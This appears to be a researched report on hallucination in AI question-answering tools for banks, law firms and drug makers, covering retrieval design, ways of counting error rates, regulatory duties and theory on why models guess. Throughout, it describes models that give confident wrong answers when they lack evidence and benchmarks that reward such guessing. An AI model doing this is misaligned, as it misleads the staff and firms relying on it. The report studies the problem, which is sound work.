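# Hallucination in AI question-answering tools used by employees in regulated industries

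## How workplace question-answering tools work, and what counts as a hallucination

Banks, law firms, hospitals and drug companies increasingly give their staff tools that answer questions in ordinary language. An employee types a question, and a large language model writes a short answer, which usually comes with links to internal documents. The model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, and it produces fluent sentences whether or not they are true. A hallucination is a statement from a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources but presented as if it were sound.

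Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of US brokerage firms have told their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Generative AI is software that writes text or makes images. Its most common use at these firms is condensing long documents and extracting facts from them, according to *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report.

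A model's training data does not include a firm's internal policies, and it goes out of date. Most workplace tools therefore search a collection of documents for relevant passages and give those passages to the model to answer from, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Yang, Bian and Tang (2026), in *RegGuard*, call it the dominant design in industry. The main alternative, further training the model on the firm's own material, takes a lot of computing power and works poorly when rules keep changing.

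### From the question to the answer

Suppose a compliance officer at a brokerage asks the firm's tool how long the firm must keep the file on a customer complaint. (The firm, its policies and the periods are invented.) The current records policy sets the correct period, which is six years from the day the firm closes the complaint. An appendix makes an exception: if the complaint has led to a lawsuit, the firm must keep the file at least until the lawsuit ends. The shared drive also holds the 2021 version of the policy, which set a four-year period, and a separate policy on emails, which sets a three-year period.

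Before the officer types anything, the tool has to turn all these documents into plain text. Yang and her colleagues' system, RegGuard, answers questions about drug regulation for compliance staff at Roche, and its collection included 454 PDF files. Ordinary text extraction failed on 140 of them, or 31%. Running those files through software that reads text from images cut the failures to five. Without that second step, the tool would have answered without using nearly a third of the PDFs, and employees couldn't have known this from its answers. At the brokerage, if the current policy is a scan and the 2021 version is an ordinary file, the tool may hold only the 2021 version, with its four-year rule.

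The tool then cuts the text into passages, or chunks. The usual method splits a document at paragraph breaks, then at smaller breaks, until every piece fits under a length limit, and lets neighbouring pieces overlap a little. Yang and colleagues point out that this can split a clause in two or put unrelated clauses in the same passage. It also leaves related text in separate passages when it sits far apart in the document, like the six-year rule and its exception in the appendix. RegGuard tries to fix this in two stages. It first joins neighbouring sentences whose similarity in meaning passes a threshold. It then looks a few groups ahead and merges groups whose average similarity passes a second threshold, as long as the result stays under the length limit. This may put the exception in the same passage as the rule. However, setting the thresholds is a matter of judgement, and if they are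 too low, RegGuard will merge rules that merely resemble each other.

To make the passages searchable, the tool converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It converts the question in the same way, and scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

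Here q is the vector for the question and d is the vector for the passage. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The tool keeps the K passages with the highest scores, and its developers choose K. A larger K makes it more likely that the right passage is included, but it also brings in irrelevant passages and may exceed the amount of text the model can take in.

Because the tool computes the two vectors separately, the score often fails to reflect conditions and exceptions. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each candidate passage to rank the candidates more accurately. RegGuard's developers trained their reranker on regulatory questions paired with the passages that answer them. A good reranker should rank the complaints rule above the email rule.

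It may not help with the 2021 policy. The old and new versions could differ by only one number, in which case their vectors would be nearly the same, and the similarity score doesn't measure which version is in force. RegGuard checks file timestamps and contents, and updates its index to match the shared drive when someone adds, changes or deletes a file. If nobody removed the old policy from the drive, the tool will keep retrieving it, so somebody has to mark which documents are current and the search has to use those marks.

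Next, the language model receives the question and the top passages and writes an answer. Even if the passages contain enough information to answer correctly ("sufficient context"), the model may misread them. If they don't, the model should decline to answer ("abstention"), but it often guesses instead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that this is partly because standard training and tests reward guessing. In many tools the model also generates the citations, so they can be wrong too.

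Finally, the officer reads the answer. She may open the linked document, or she may just forward "four years" to the records team, who destroy a file that the firm needed to keep for two more years. People tend to scrutinize a machine's output less than they should, which is known as automation bias, and a tidy answer with a link does little to discourage this.

### The kinds of error

The officer's question can go wrong in at least seven ways.

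| Error | What the officer gets | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| False in the world | "Seven years" | No policy, old or new, contains this period |
| Unsupported by the source | "Six years", though no retrieved passage covers complaint files | True, but the tool had no evidence for it |
| Outdated source | "Four years", with a link to the 2021 policy | The source supports it, and it is false |
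| Wrong citation | "Six years", with a link to the email policy | True, but the link does not back it up |
| False acceptance | "Three years", when the search found only the email policy | The tool should have declined |
| False refusal | "I could not find this", though the search found the six-year rule | The tool should have answered |
| Omission | "Six years", with no mention of lawsuits | True as far as it goes, and dangerous if there is a lawsuit |

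The types overlap. The answer "seven years" is both false and unsupported. An answer is a false acceptance if the tool should not have answered at all, even if the model happens to write the correct "six years".

The distinction between a true answer and a grounded one, meaning an answer that the retrieved passages support, causes the most trouble in practice. An automatic checker that compares answers only with the retrieved passages would pass the four-year answer, which is grounded but wrong, and flag the unsupported "six years", which is true. The four-year answer is probably also the worst one for the officer to receive, because if she opens the link to check it, she finds "four years" in one of her own firm's policies. The false refusal delays her by ten minutes and leads her to call a colleague.

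How many of the seven answers are hallucinations depends on the definition. OpenAI uses the word for plausible but false statements, which covers three rows of the table: the seven-year, four-year and three-year answers. The definition at the start of this section also includes unsupported statements, which adds the "six years" answer that was correct by luck and arguably the one with the wrong link. FINRA counts information that is "inaccurate or misleading" and presented as fact, and a regulator could well find an answer misleading if it leaves out the lawsuit exception. Yang and colleagues shift definitions within a single paper, first describing hallucination as plausible but incorrect information and a page later including unsupported content. None of these definitions covers the false refusal, although staff will stop using a tool that refuses too often.

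### What a hallucination rate counts

Even when everyone agrees on which answers are wrong, the percentage of errors can be calculated in several ways. In an invented test of 100 questions, a tool refuses 20 and answers 80, and 8 of the 80 answers are wrong. The answers contain 400 separate factual claims, 10 of them false.

| What the tester divides | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by all questions | 8 / 100 | 8% |
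| Wrong answers by questions answered | 8 / 80 | 10% |
| False claims by all claims | 10 / 400 | 2.5% |
| Wrong answers by questions not answered correctly | 8 / (8 + 20) | 29% |

All four figures describe the same tool on the same day, so a vendor could advertise 2.5% and a critic could publish 29% without either of them lying.

The 10% is the most useful figure for an employee deciding whether to trust an answer, because it leaves out the questions the tool declined. The 8% suits a manager estimating how many wrong answers a month's questions will produce. The 29% measures how often the tool, when it doesn't give a right answer, gives a wrong one instead of declining. This measure can make a very accurate tool look bad, since one that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and got the other wrong would score 100%.

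The rate per claim is the easiest to lower without correcting any wrong answers. If the tool added another 400 true but trivial claims to its answers, the rate would fall to 1.25%. The rate also doesn't count omissions, since a missing exception is not a claim.

Refusals change all of these numbers. Suppose the developers make the tool more cautious, and it declines 20 more questions, of which it used to get 4 wrong and 16 right. Wrong answers fall to 4% of questions, 6.7% of answers and 9% of the questions not answered correctly, but right answers also fall, from 72 to 56. A tool that refused every question would give no wrong answers but would be useless. A rate therefore means little unless refusals are reported with it, preferably split by whether the passages contained the answer.

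Published results show how much this matters. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got slightly more questions right, 24% against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Ranked on accuracy alone, it wins. But it declined only 1% of the questions, while the newer model declined 52%. The wrong answers, counted in three ways, look like this:

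| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

OpenAI publishes the first row and calls it the hallucination rate; the other two are calculated from its figures. The newer model does better in every row, but by very different margins. In the middle row, which is the one that matters to someone reading an answer, it is still wrong more than half the time. SimpleQA is a hard trivia test, so these percentages don't carry over to a tool that searches a firm's own documents, although the same calculations do.

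### The duties that make a wrong answer costly

In this report, an industry is regulated when a public authority or professional body sets duties for how firms or professionals do their work, checks that they meet those duties, and can punish them if they don't. In such an industry, the four-year answer can put the firm in breach even if no customer notices. The firm or professional remains responsible for meeting the duty, regardless of who built the tool.

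FINRA applies its existing rules, which it describes as technologically neutral, to US brokerage firms' use of generative AI. The main one is Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. If a firm relies on generative AI within that system, FINRA suggests that its procedures address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. A compliance officer who sets retention periods from the tool's answers has arguably made it part of the system. FINRA also lists misinterpretation of rules or policies among the risks, and this is the risk the officer faces. Its suggested precautions include testing before use, logs of questions and answers, a record of which model version was running, and regular human checks for errors. FINRA says firms "may want to consider" these precautions, so the binding requirement is still Rule 3110. The 2027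 edition of the report, which FINRA released on 7 December 2026, discusses AI agents, software that carries out tasks in several steps with little human involvement. Almazora notes FINRA's concern that agents can compound hallucinated errors.

US banks have less guidance on these tools. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from decisions that rest on a faulty or misused model. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative AI because the technology is novel and changing quickly, and leaves each bank's own risk management to decide on controls for whatever the guidance does not cover. The guidance does describe practices that would suit a question-answering tool: testing before first use, monitoring afterwards, challenge by independent experts, and checks on products from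 outside vendors.

The guidance would not have been enforceable in any case. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. The guidance also gives no number for how often a bank's tool may be wrong. One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. Nearly three months later, the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA) still described that request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

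Drug manufacturers in the European Union may get the most specific rules, but these are not yet in force. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* proposed adding Annex 22, on the selection, training, validation and oversight of AI models, to the industry's code of good manufacturing practice. The draft annex covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use large language models for these. For less critical work, qualified people would have to check that the model's outputs were fit for purpose.

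That position may soften. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *Good manufacturing practice*, which announced a workshop for June and July 2026. The agency asked the invited experts how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain hallucinations, and whether any critical decisions would remain unsafe to leave to generative AI even with guardrails and human oversight. According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, publication of the annex was planned for early 2027. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online.

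Two of the draft's clauses bear directly on error rates, though they were written for more predictable kinds of model. Clause 4.3 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. This is the closest any of these texts comes to setting a permitted error rate. It obliges a manufacturer to measure how often its own staff make mistakes, which few are likely to have done. Clause 10.5 covers models that a company has tested less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. Depending on how critical the use is, that person may have to review every output.

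Bhandari describes a case in which such a review failed. A client's AI tool classified manufacturing incidents by risk. Each classification looked plausible, and the quality team approved them all. The reviewers noticed that one site never received a "high" rating only when they compared several months of results by site. The tool had learned from a plant that made sterile products, and this site did packaging. The tool was a classifier, but a question-answering tool that keeps retrieving the 2021 policy would produce the same sort of error, and each answer would look fine by itself.

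In American legal practice, lawyers are personally responsible for checking a tool's output. The American Bar Association concluded in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 that a lawyer who relies on generative AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach the duty of competence. The opinion interprets the model rules of conduct on which most states base their own. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has already tested a tool on a sample of contracts, for example, may not need to reread every contract it summarises, which is much the same trade-off between testing and review as in the European draft. Court filings carry a stricter duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Judges have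 sanctioned lawyers whose filings cited cases that a chatbot had made up.

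## Why a model answers when it does not know: the theory

If the search finds only the email policy, the compliance officer's tool may still answer "three years". A careful colleague would say he couldn't find the rule. The most developed explanation of why a model guesses instead comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026). It is the final version of a September 2025 OpenAI preprint, and three of its four authors work or worked at OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training leaves a model unable to tell some false statements from true ones, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward it for answering anyway.

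### Generating a statement and judging it

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, which gives it a probability for every possible piece of text. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors. They then consider the task of deciding whether a statement is valid, which is easier than writing.

Any pretrained model can do this job after a fashion. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half of the test consists of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and the other half of errors picked at random from E. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share of the test it gets wrong err_iiv, for "is it valid". The paper's first theorem connects this to err, the share of false statements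 among those the model generates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing how often the accepted statements appear in the model's output with how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, whenever these frequencies differ, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions.

The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the test. A false statement that the model accepts has a probability of more than 1/|E| in its output, but only 1/(2|E|) in the test. The model can also fail the test by rejecting true statements. If it is calibrated, it generates the statements it rejects about as often as they occur in the training text. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this rejected output, so the rest of it must be false.

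Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all the errors but also the true date, and err_iiv is one half. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the rate of false dates is then at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Counting directly gives 364 out of 365, also 99.7%.

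### Facts that appear once, or never

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell good spelling from bad, and it makes few spelling mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds approximately when the training set is large:

hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The facts that appear once matter because they show how much is missing from the data, not because the model has forgotten them. This is based on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a sample that occurs exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday notices concern people mentioned nowhere else in the sample, then about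 a fifth of further notices will probably concern people who are not in it. A model that imitates the full range of such notices has to make up dates for those people.

Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the capitals appear many times in the training data. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the type of model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This may also explain why chatbots have made up court cases.

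A firm's internal facts are even harder for a model to get right, because they usually don't appear in its training data at all. Training the model further on the firm's own documents might not help much, since a policy usually states each rule only once.

The model was, however, trained on many other firms' policies, so it can produce an answer of the right kind. If there are ten plausible retention periods, a blind guess will be wrong 90% of the time, and some familiarity with the industry might bring that down to 80%. This is better than the 99.7% error rate for guessing birthdays, but it may be more dangerous in practice, because a tool that is sometimes right can keep staff's trust for longer than one that is almost always wrong.

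### Why guessing pays in a test

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to make it more truthful, and this removes many hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist largely because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Of the ten influential tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could rate it below an answer containing factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they end up choosing versions that guess.

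A model with a search tool is still rewarded for guessing whenever the search fails to find the answer, as OpenAI's preprint points out.

An experiment in the Nature paper shows what accuracy scoring can cost. The researchers put each question to a model twice and had it decline if the two answers disagreed. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the trivia test from the first section, and four leading models of early 2026. These are the results for two of them, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores:

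| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |

The change removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

### Stating the price of an error

The proposed remedy is to write the scoring rule into the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t and tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a chance q of being right, the average score from answering is

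q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t, so the model should answer when it is more than t sure and decline otherwise. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because it will score 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average. At 80% it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. (For t = 0.75 the preprint prints a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3, which is what the Nature version uses.)

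The rule can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. The hypothetical tool in the first section got 72 questions right and 8 wrong, and declined 20. Its more cautious version got 56 right and 4 wrong, so it ranks lower on accuracy. At t = 0.9, however, each wrong answer loses 9 points. The first version then scores 72 − 8 × 9 = 0, the same as a tool that refuses every question, while the cautious version scores 56 − 4 × 9 = 20.

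Someone still has to choose t. Setting it at 0.9 means judging that one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good. A t of 0.9 may be about right for a question about office procedure, but much too low for a question where a wrong answer could lead the records team to destroy evidence.

A stated rule also makes comparisons between models fairer. In the first section's comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than a newer, more cautious model. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to make their best guess, the newer model scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%. It had trailed only because it declined to answer more often.

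When tested on this rule, the four leading models mostly declined more often as t rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

Smaller open models do worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four such models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered refusals by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised them. The wording affected refusals far more than the threshold did. A firm that tells its tool to answer only when it is 90% sure could therefore see refusals jump and wrongly conclude that the tool is applying a 90% standard.

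Models may have some estimate of their own reliability and still answer when they should decline. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence? (2026)* found that the confidence models reported stayed stable as the penalty for errors rose. The models failed to decline even when the penalty made declining the better choice, and their scores on hard questions fell well below zero.

Training can help. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single small model to follow whatever target the user states. They traced an earlier failure to the training algorithm, which rescaled the rewards within each batch of sampled answers and so mostly erased the difference between small and large penalties. They removed the rescaling, then gradually shrank the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 0.1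 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. The next section covers controlled tests of how often current models guess when they have retrieved documents to work from.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several proofs appear to show that engineering cannot eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala gave an early version of the argument about facts that appear only once in the training data in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, go further and prove that a model will almost certainly hallucinate if any significant share of its statements comes from outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone won't prevent this.

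The proof assumes that the model cannot tell true statements from false ones outside its training data. This doesn't describe a workplace tool that has retrieved the right policy. The six-year rule was not in the model's training data, but the policy passage states the correct period. The assumption fits much better when the search has failed.

A separate argument comes from the theory of computation. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) explains that any program that must answer yes or no to every question in a rich enough area of mathematics will get some wrong. This follows from results of the 1930s, such as Turing's proof that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop.

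OpenAI's reply is that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Its preprint describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". By the first theorem, a system that makes no errors can't be calibrated, meaning that it no longer imitates its training text. But only a model fresh from pretraining has to be calibrated, and later training can change that.

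The reply is correct but proves little, since a system that refuses every question never hallucinates either. Imamura argues that the real issue is how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong. He shows that in parts of mathematics the limit is strict. No program can answer yes to every statement that standard arithmetic proves and no to every statement that it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the others. This is a worst-case result that does not imply anything about how often a workplace tool will be wrong, and looking up a retention period, for example, is not a problem of this kind.

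In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) raises an objection that matters more for such a tool. Xu argues that "I don't know" can't take the place of generalisation. A system that has the facts 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2 without being given the answer. Similarly, if the officer's complaint has led to a lawsuit, the tool has to combine the six-year rule with the exception in the appendix, and there may be no document that states the result for her case. Each such step can go wrong. Xu adds that a second model trained to catch the errors also has to generalise, so it will make mistakes too.

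Xu also describes a more hopeful proof, by Suzuki and colleagues, that enough good data and suitable training can make the chance of hallucination arbitrarily small. He accepts this where future questions resemble past ones, but denies that they always will. A regulated firm whose rules change every year has reason to agree with him.

A tool can avoid every error by declining enough questions, so a firm should worry about how many right answers the tool gives up for each wrong one it avoids, not about whether errors are inevitable. In the invented test, the cautious version gave up 16 right answers to avoid 4 wrong ones, a ratio of four to one. That raises its score at t = 0.9, where a wrong answer loses nine points, but lowers it at t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one.

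### What happens inside the model

To decline at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal that it doesn't have the answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched ten open models for such a signal. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin a refusal. The higher score matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

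The researchers used three sets of questions. In one, they had removed a document needed for the answer, much as a failed search would leave it out. The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did contain information that something was missing. But the difference still favoured answering for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

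A small share of each model's components, typically about 5%, drove the decision to answer or decline. Those that push towards answering tended to act in earlier layers of the network. Those that push towards declining were mostly near the end and were often too weak to reverse the earlier effect. When the researchers trained a small separate program to read these components, it chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models themselves. It also cut false refusals from 32% to 13%. To copy this, a firm would need access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't normally give.

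The study covers only questions that the model could not have answered. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined wrong answers to ordinary factual questions and found that some look much like correct recall inside the model. These errors come from strong associations. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model may answer "Chicago" because his name appears so often near that word.

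The researchers tested two small open models on 12,293 factual prompts each. Llama 3 got 8,787 of them wrong, and about 16% of these errors involved a strong association, as in the Chicago example. The researchers then tried several ways of detecting errors, including reading the model's internal states and checking the probability it gave its answer. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For Llama 3, the detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on errors without a strong association, but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on errors with one. Training the model to refuse also worked less well on the second type. It learned to refuse 82% of new questions of the first type and 33% of the second.

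The two findings are compatible. A missing fact often leaves a sign inside the model, while a misleading association can look like knowledge. If so, a question about an obscure internal form might be fairly safe, because the model has nothing to associate with it. A question about complaint files could be riskier, because the model's training data includes many public rules on keeping records. Neither study tested workplace questions, so both examples are guesses.

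### The error rate of a retrieval system

The two routes to a wrong answer, misreading good passages and guessing without them, can be combined in one formula. Let p be the chance that the retrieved passages give the model sufficient context, and e the chance that it then answers wrongly. Let a be the chance that it answers without sufficient context, and w the chance that such an answer is wrong. Then

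wrong-answer rate = p·e + (1 − p)·a·w

If staff ask 1,000 questions and the invented values are p = 0.9, e = 0.03, a = 0.6 and w = 0.8, the search succeeds for 900 questions, and the model misreads the passages for 27 of them. The search fails for the other 100, and the model answers 60 of these, 48 of them wrongly. In total, 75 of the 1,000 questions (7.5%) get wrong answers, and nearly two-thirds of those wrong answers come from the 100 questions for which the search failed.

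The firm could improve the search, or it could make the model guess less:

| | Wrong | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 7.5% | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| Better search (p = 0.97) | 4.35% | 94.45% | 1.2% |
| Fewer guesses (a = 0.2) | 4.3% | 87.7% | 8.0% |
| Both | 3.4% | 94.2% | 2.4% |

Either change alone brings the wrong-answer rate down to about 4.3%. The better search also adds six percentage points of right answers, while the more cautious model loses a few right answers it used to get by luck. Once the firm has made one change, the other helps much less, because both affect the same term of the formula.

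Under the scoring rule at t = 0.9, an answer without sufficient context would score 0.2 − 0.8 × 9 = −7 on average, and an answer with it would score 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.7. A model that followed the rule and could always tell the two situations apart would answer only when it had sufficient context. Its wrong-answer rate would be 2.7%, and all of those errors would come from misreading.

Real models can't always tell the questions they can answer from those they can't. The formula has no term for false refusals, so it leaves out the right answers lost this way. A model that is pushed to guess less will probably also decline some questions whose answers are in the material it was given. If it declined a tenth of those questions, the share of right answers would fall by almost nine percentage points.

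The formula also assumes that a firm can change one of the four quantities without affecting the others. Retrieving more passages raises p, but the irrelevant ones among them may also raise e. The value of a also varies from question to question. When the search returns nothing relevant, the model has some reason to decline. When it returns only the 2021 policy, the context looks sufficient but isn't, so the model will nearly always answer, and nearly always wrongly. If 2% of questions retrieve only an outdated document like this, they add about two percentage points to the rate of wrong answers, and making the model more cautious will hardly reduce that.

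The total leaves out some errors. With the starting values, 1.2% of questions get an answer that is correct by luck, and the formula counts these answers as right although nothing in the passages supports them. It also leaves out wrong links, as well as omissions unless the tester marks an incomplete answer as wrong. The formula covers only the tool's output before anyone has checked it. The experiments on expert review address how many errors survive that check. The formula also gives every wrong answer the same weight, whether it leads the officer to misquote the canteen's opening hours or to destroy the file on a live lawsuit.

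## Controlled tests of retrieval and refusal

A tool's error rate depends heavily on how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer, and the leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they do this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this tendency by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The testers give the model 6,000 hard questions on subjects such as law, health and business, with no documents or search tool, and tell it to answer only if it is confident.

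OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm gives figures of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It calls this figure the hallucination rate:

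wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

As the first section showed, a rate of this kind can be high even when most answers are right. It can also be low when most answers are wrong, as the results for one of these two older models from 2025 show:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
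| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the last column leaves out partly right answers. Haiku guessed far less than GPT-5, but it also knew less, so slightly more than half of each model's answers were wrong. The rate is still an upper limit on the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly. At 4%, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to at most 4% of the questions, however little it knew.

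Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were hard for leading models, so these rates would be too high for everyday questions. They also publish an index that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which is the scoring rule from the previous section with t = 0.5. Only three of the 36 models they tested in 2025 scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

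### What retrieval changes

A tool that searches documents can fail because the search missed the answer or because the model misused what the search found. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated these two causes. It used about 1,450 questions from three public collections. Each question came with a set of passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled whether they were sufficient to answer it. On 115 deliberately difficult cases, the model's labels matched people's 93% of the time.

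Retrieval raised the share of right answers. The larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did very well when the context contained enough information to answer the question, but when it didn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Two smaller models often gave wrong answers or declined even with sufficient context, so better search alone would not have fixed these failures. In one collection of questions that require combining two to four facts, 55% lacked sufficient context. On this collection, the models gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

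The leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, either by using facts learned in training or by inferring the answer from part of the evidence. Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would lose these correct answers. A bank might accept that loss, since nobody could trace such an answer to a source.

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. By this standard, the brokerage's 2021 records policy is sufficient context for the compliance officer's question, although it leads to the false answer "four years". If the search returned both versions of the policy and nothing showed which was in force, the context would be insufficient because the passages contradict each other. A tool that checked for sufficiency in this sense would decline to answer in that case,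 but would answer wrongly if it retrieved only the 2021 policy.

Models may have learned the answers to many public test questions in training, but not the contents of a firm's internal documents. Company accounts are a closer match to those documents. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested twenty models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. Every model received the same five passages for each question. For 575 questions (19%), the passages didn't contain the full answer. The models were right 77.9% of the time when the passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they weren't. The second figure is far below the 35–62% in the earlier study, partly because Spörer also marked incomplete answers as wrong.

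Spörer sorted the models' 20,682 failures by cause. Retrieval accounted for 48.9%, misreading of the passages for 44.7% and fabrication for 9.1%, with some overlap between the last two. He concludes that better search offers more room for improvement than a better model. The published figures allow a rough check, if the questions on which the search failed are otherwise no harder than the rest:

| | Right, of all questions |
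|---|---|
| Average model, actual search | 65% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 4.6), actual search | 74% |
| Average model, perfect search | 78% |
| Best model, perfect search | 88% |

Perfect search would add 13 percentage points to the average model's score, more than the 9 points gained by switching to the best model. With both, about one answer in eight would still be wrong or incomplete.

The same calculation casts doubt on Spörer's finding that three of the models beat people who worked from the full reports with no time pressure. Those people got 82.8% right, but their score covers all the questions, while the models' scores leave out those on which the search failed. Over all the questions, the best model gets about 74%.

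Fabrication was rare in some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 0.08%, yet it got only 76.6% of answers right when the passages were sufficient. Spörer counts a claim as a hallucination only if the passages don't support it. If a model takes last year's revenue from a table and reports it as this year's, he counts an error but no hallucination. That error would still mislead an analyst, so accuracy is the more useful measure.

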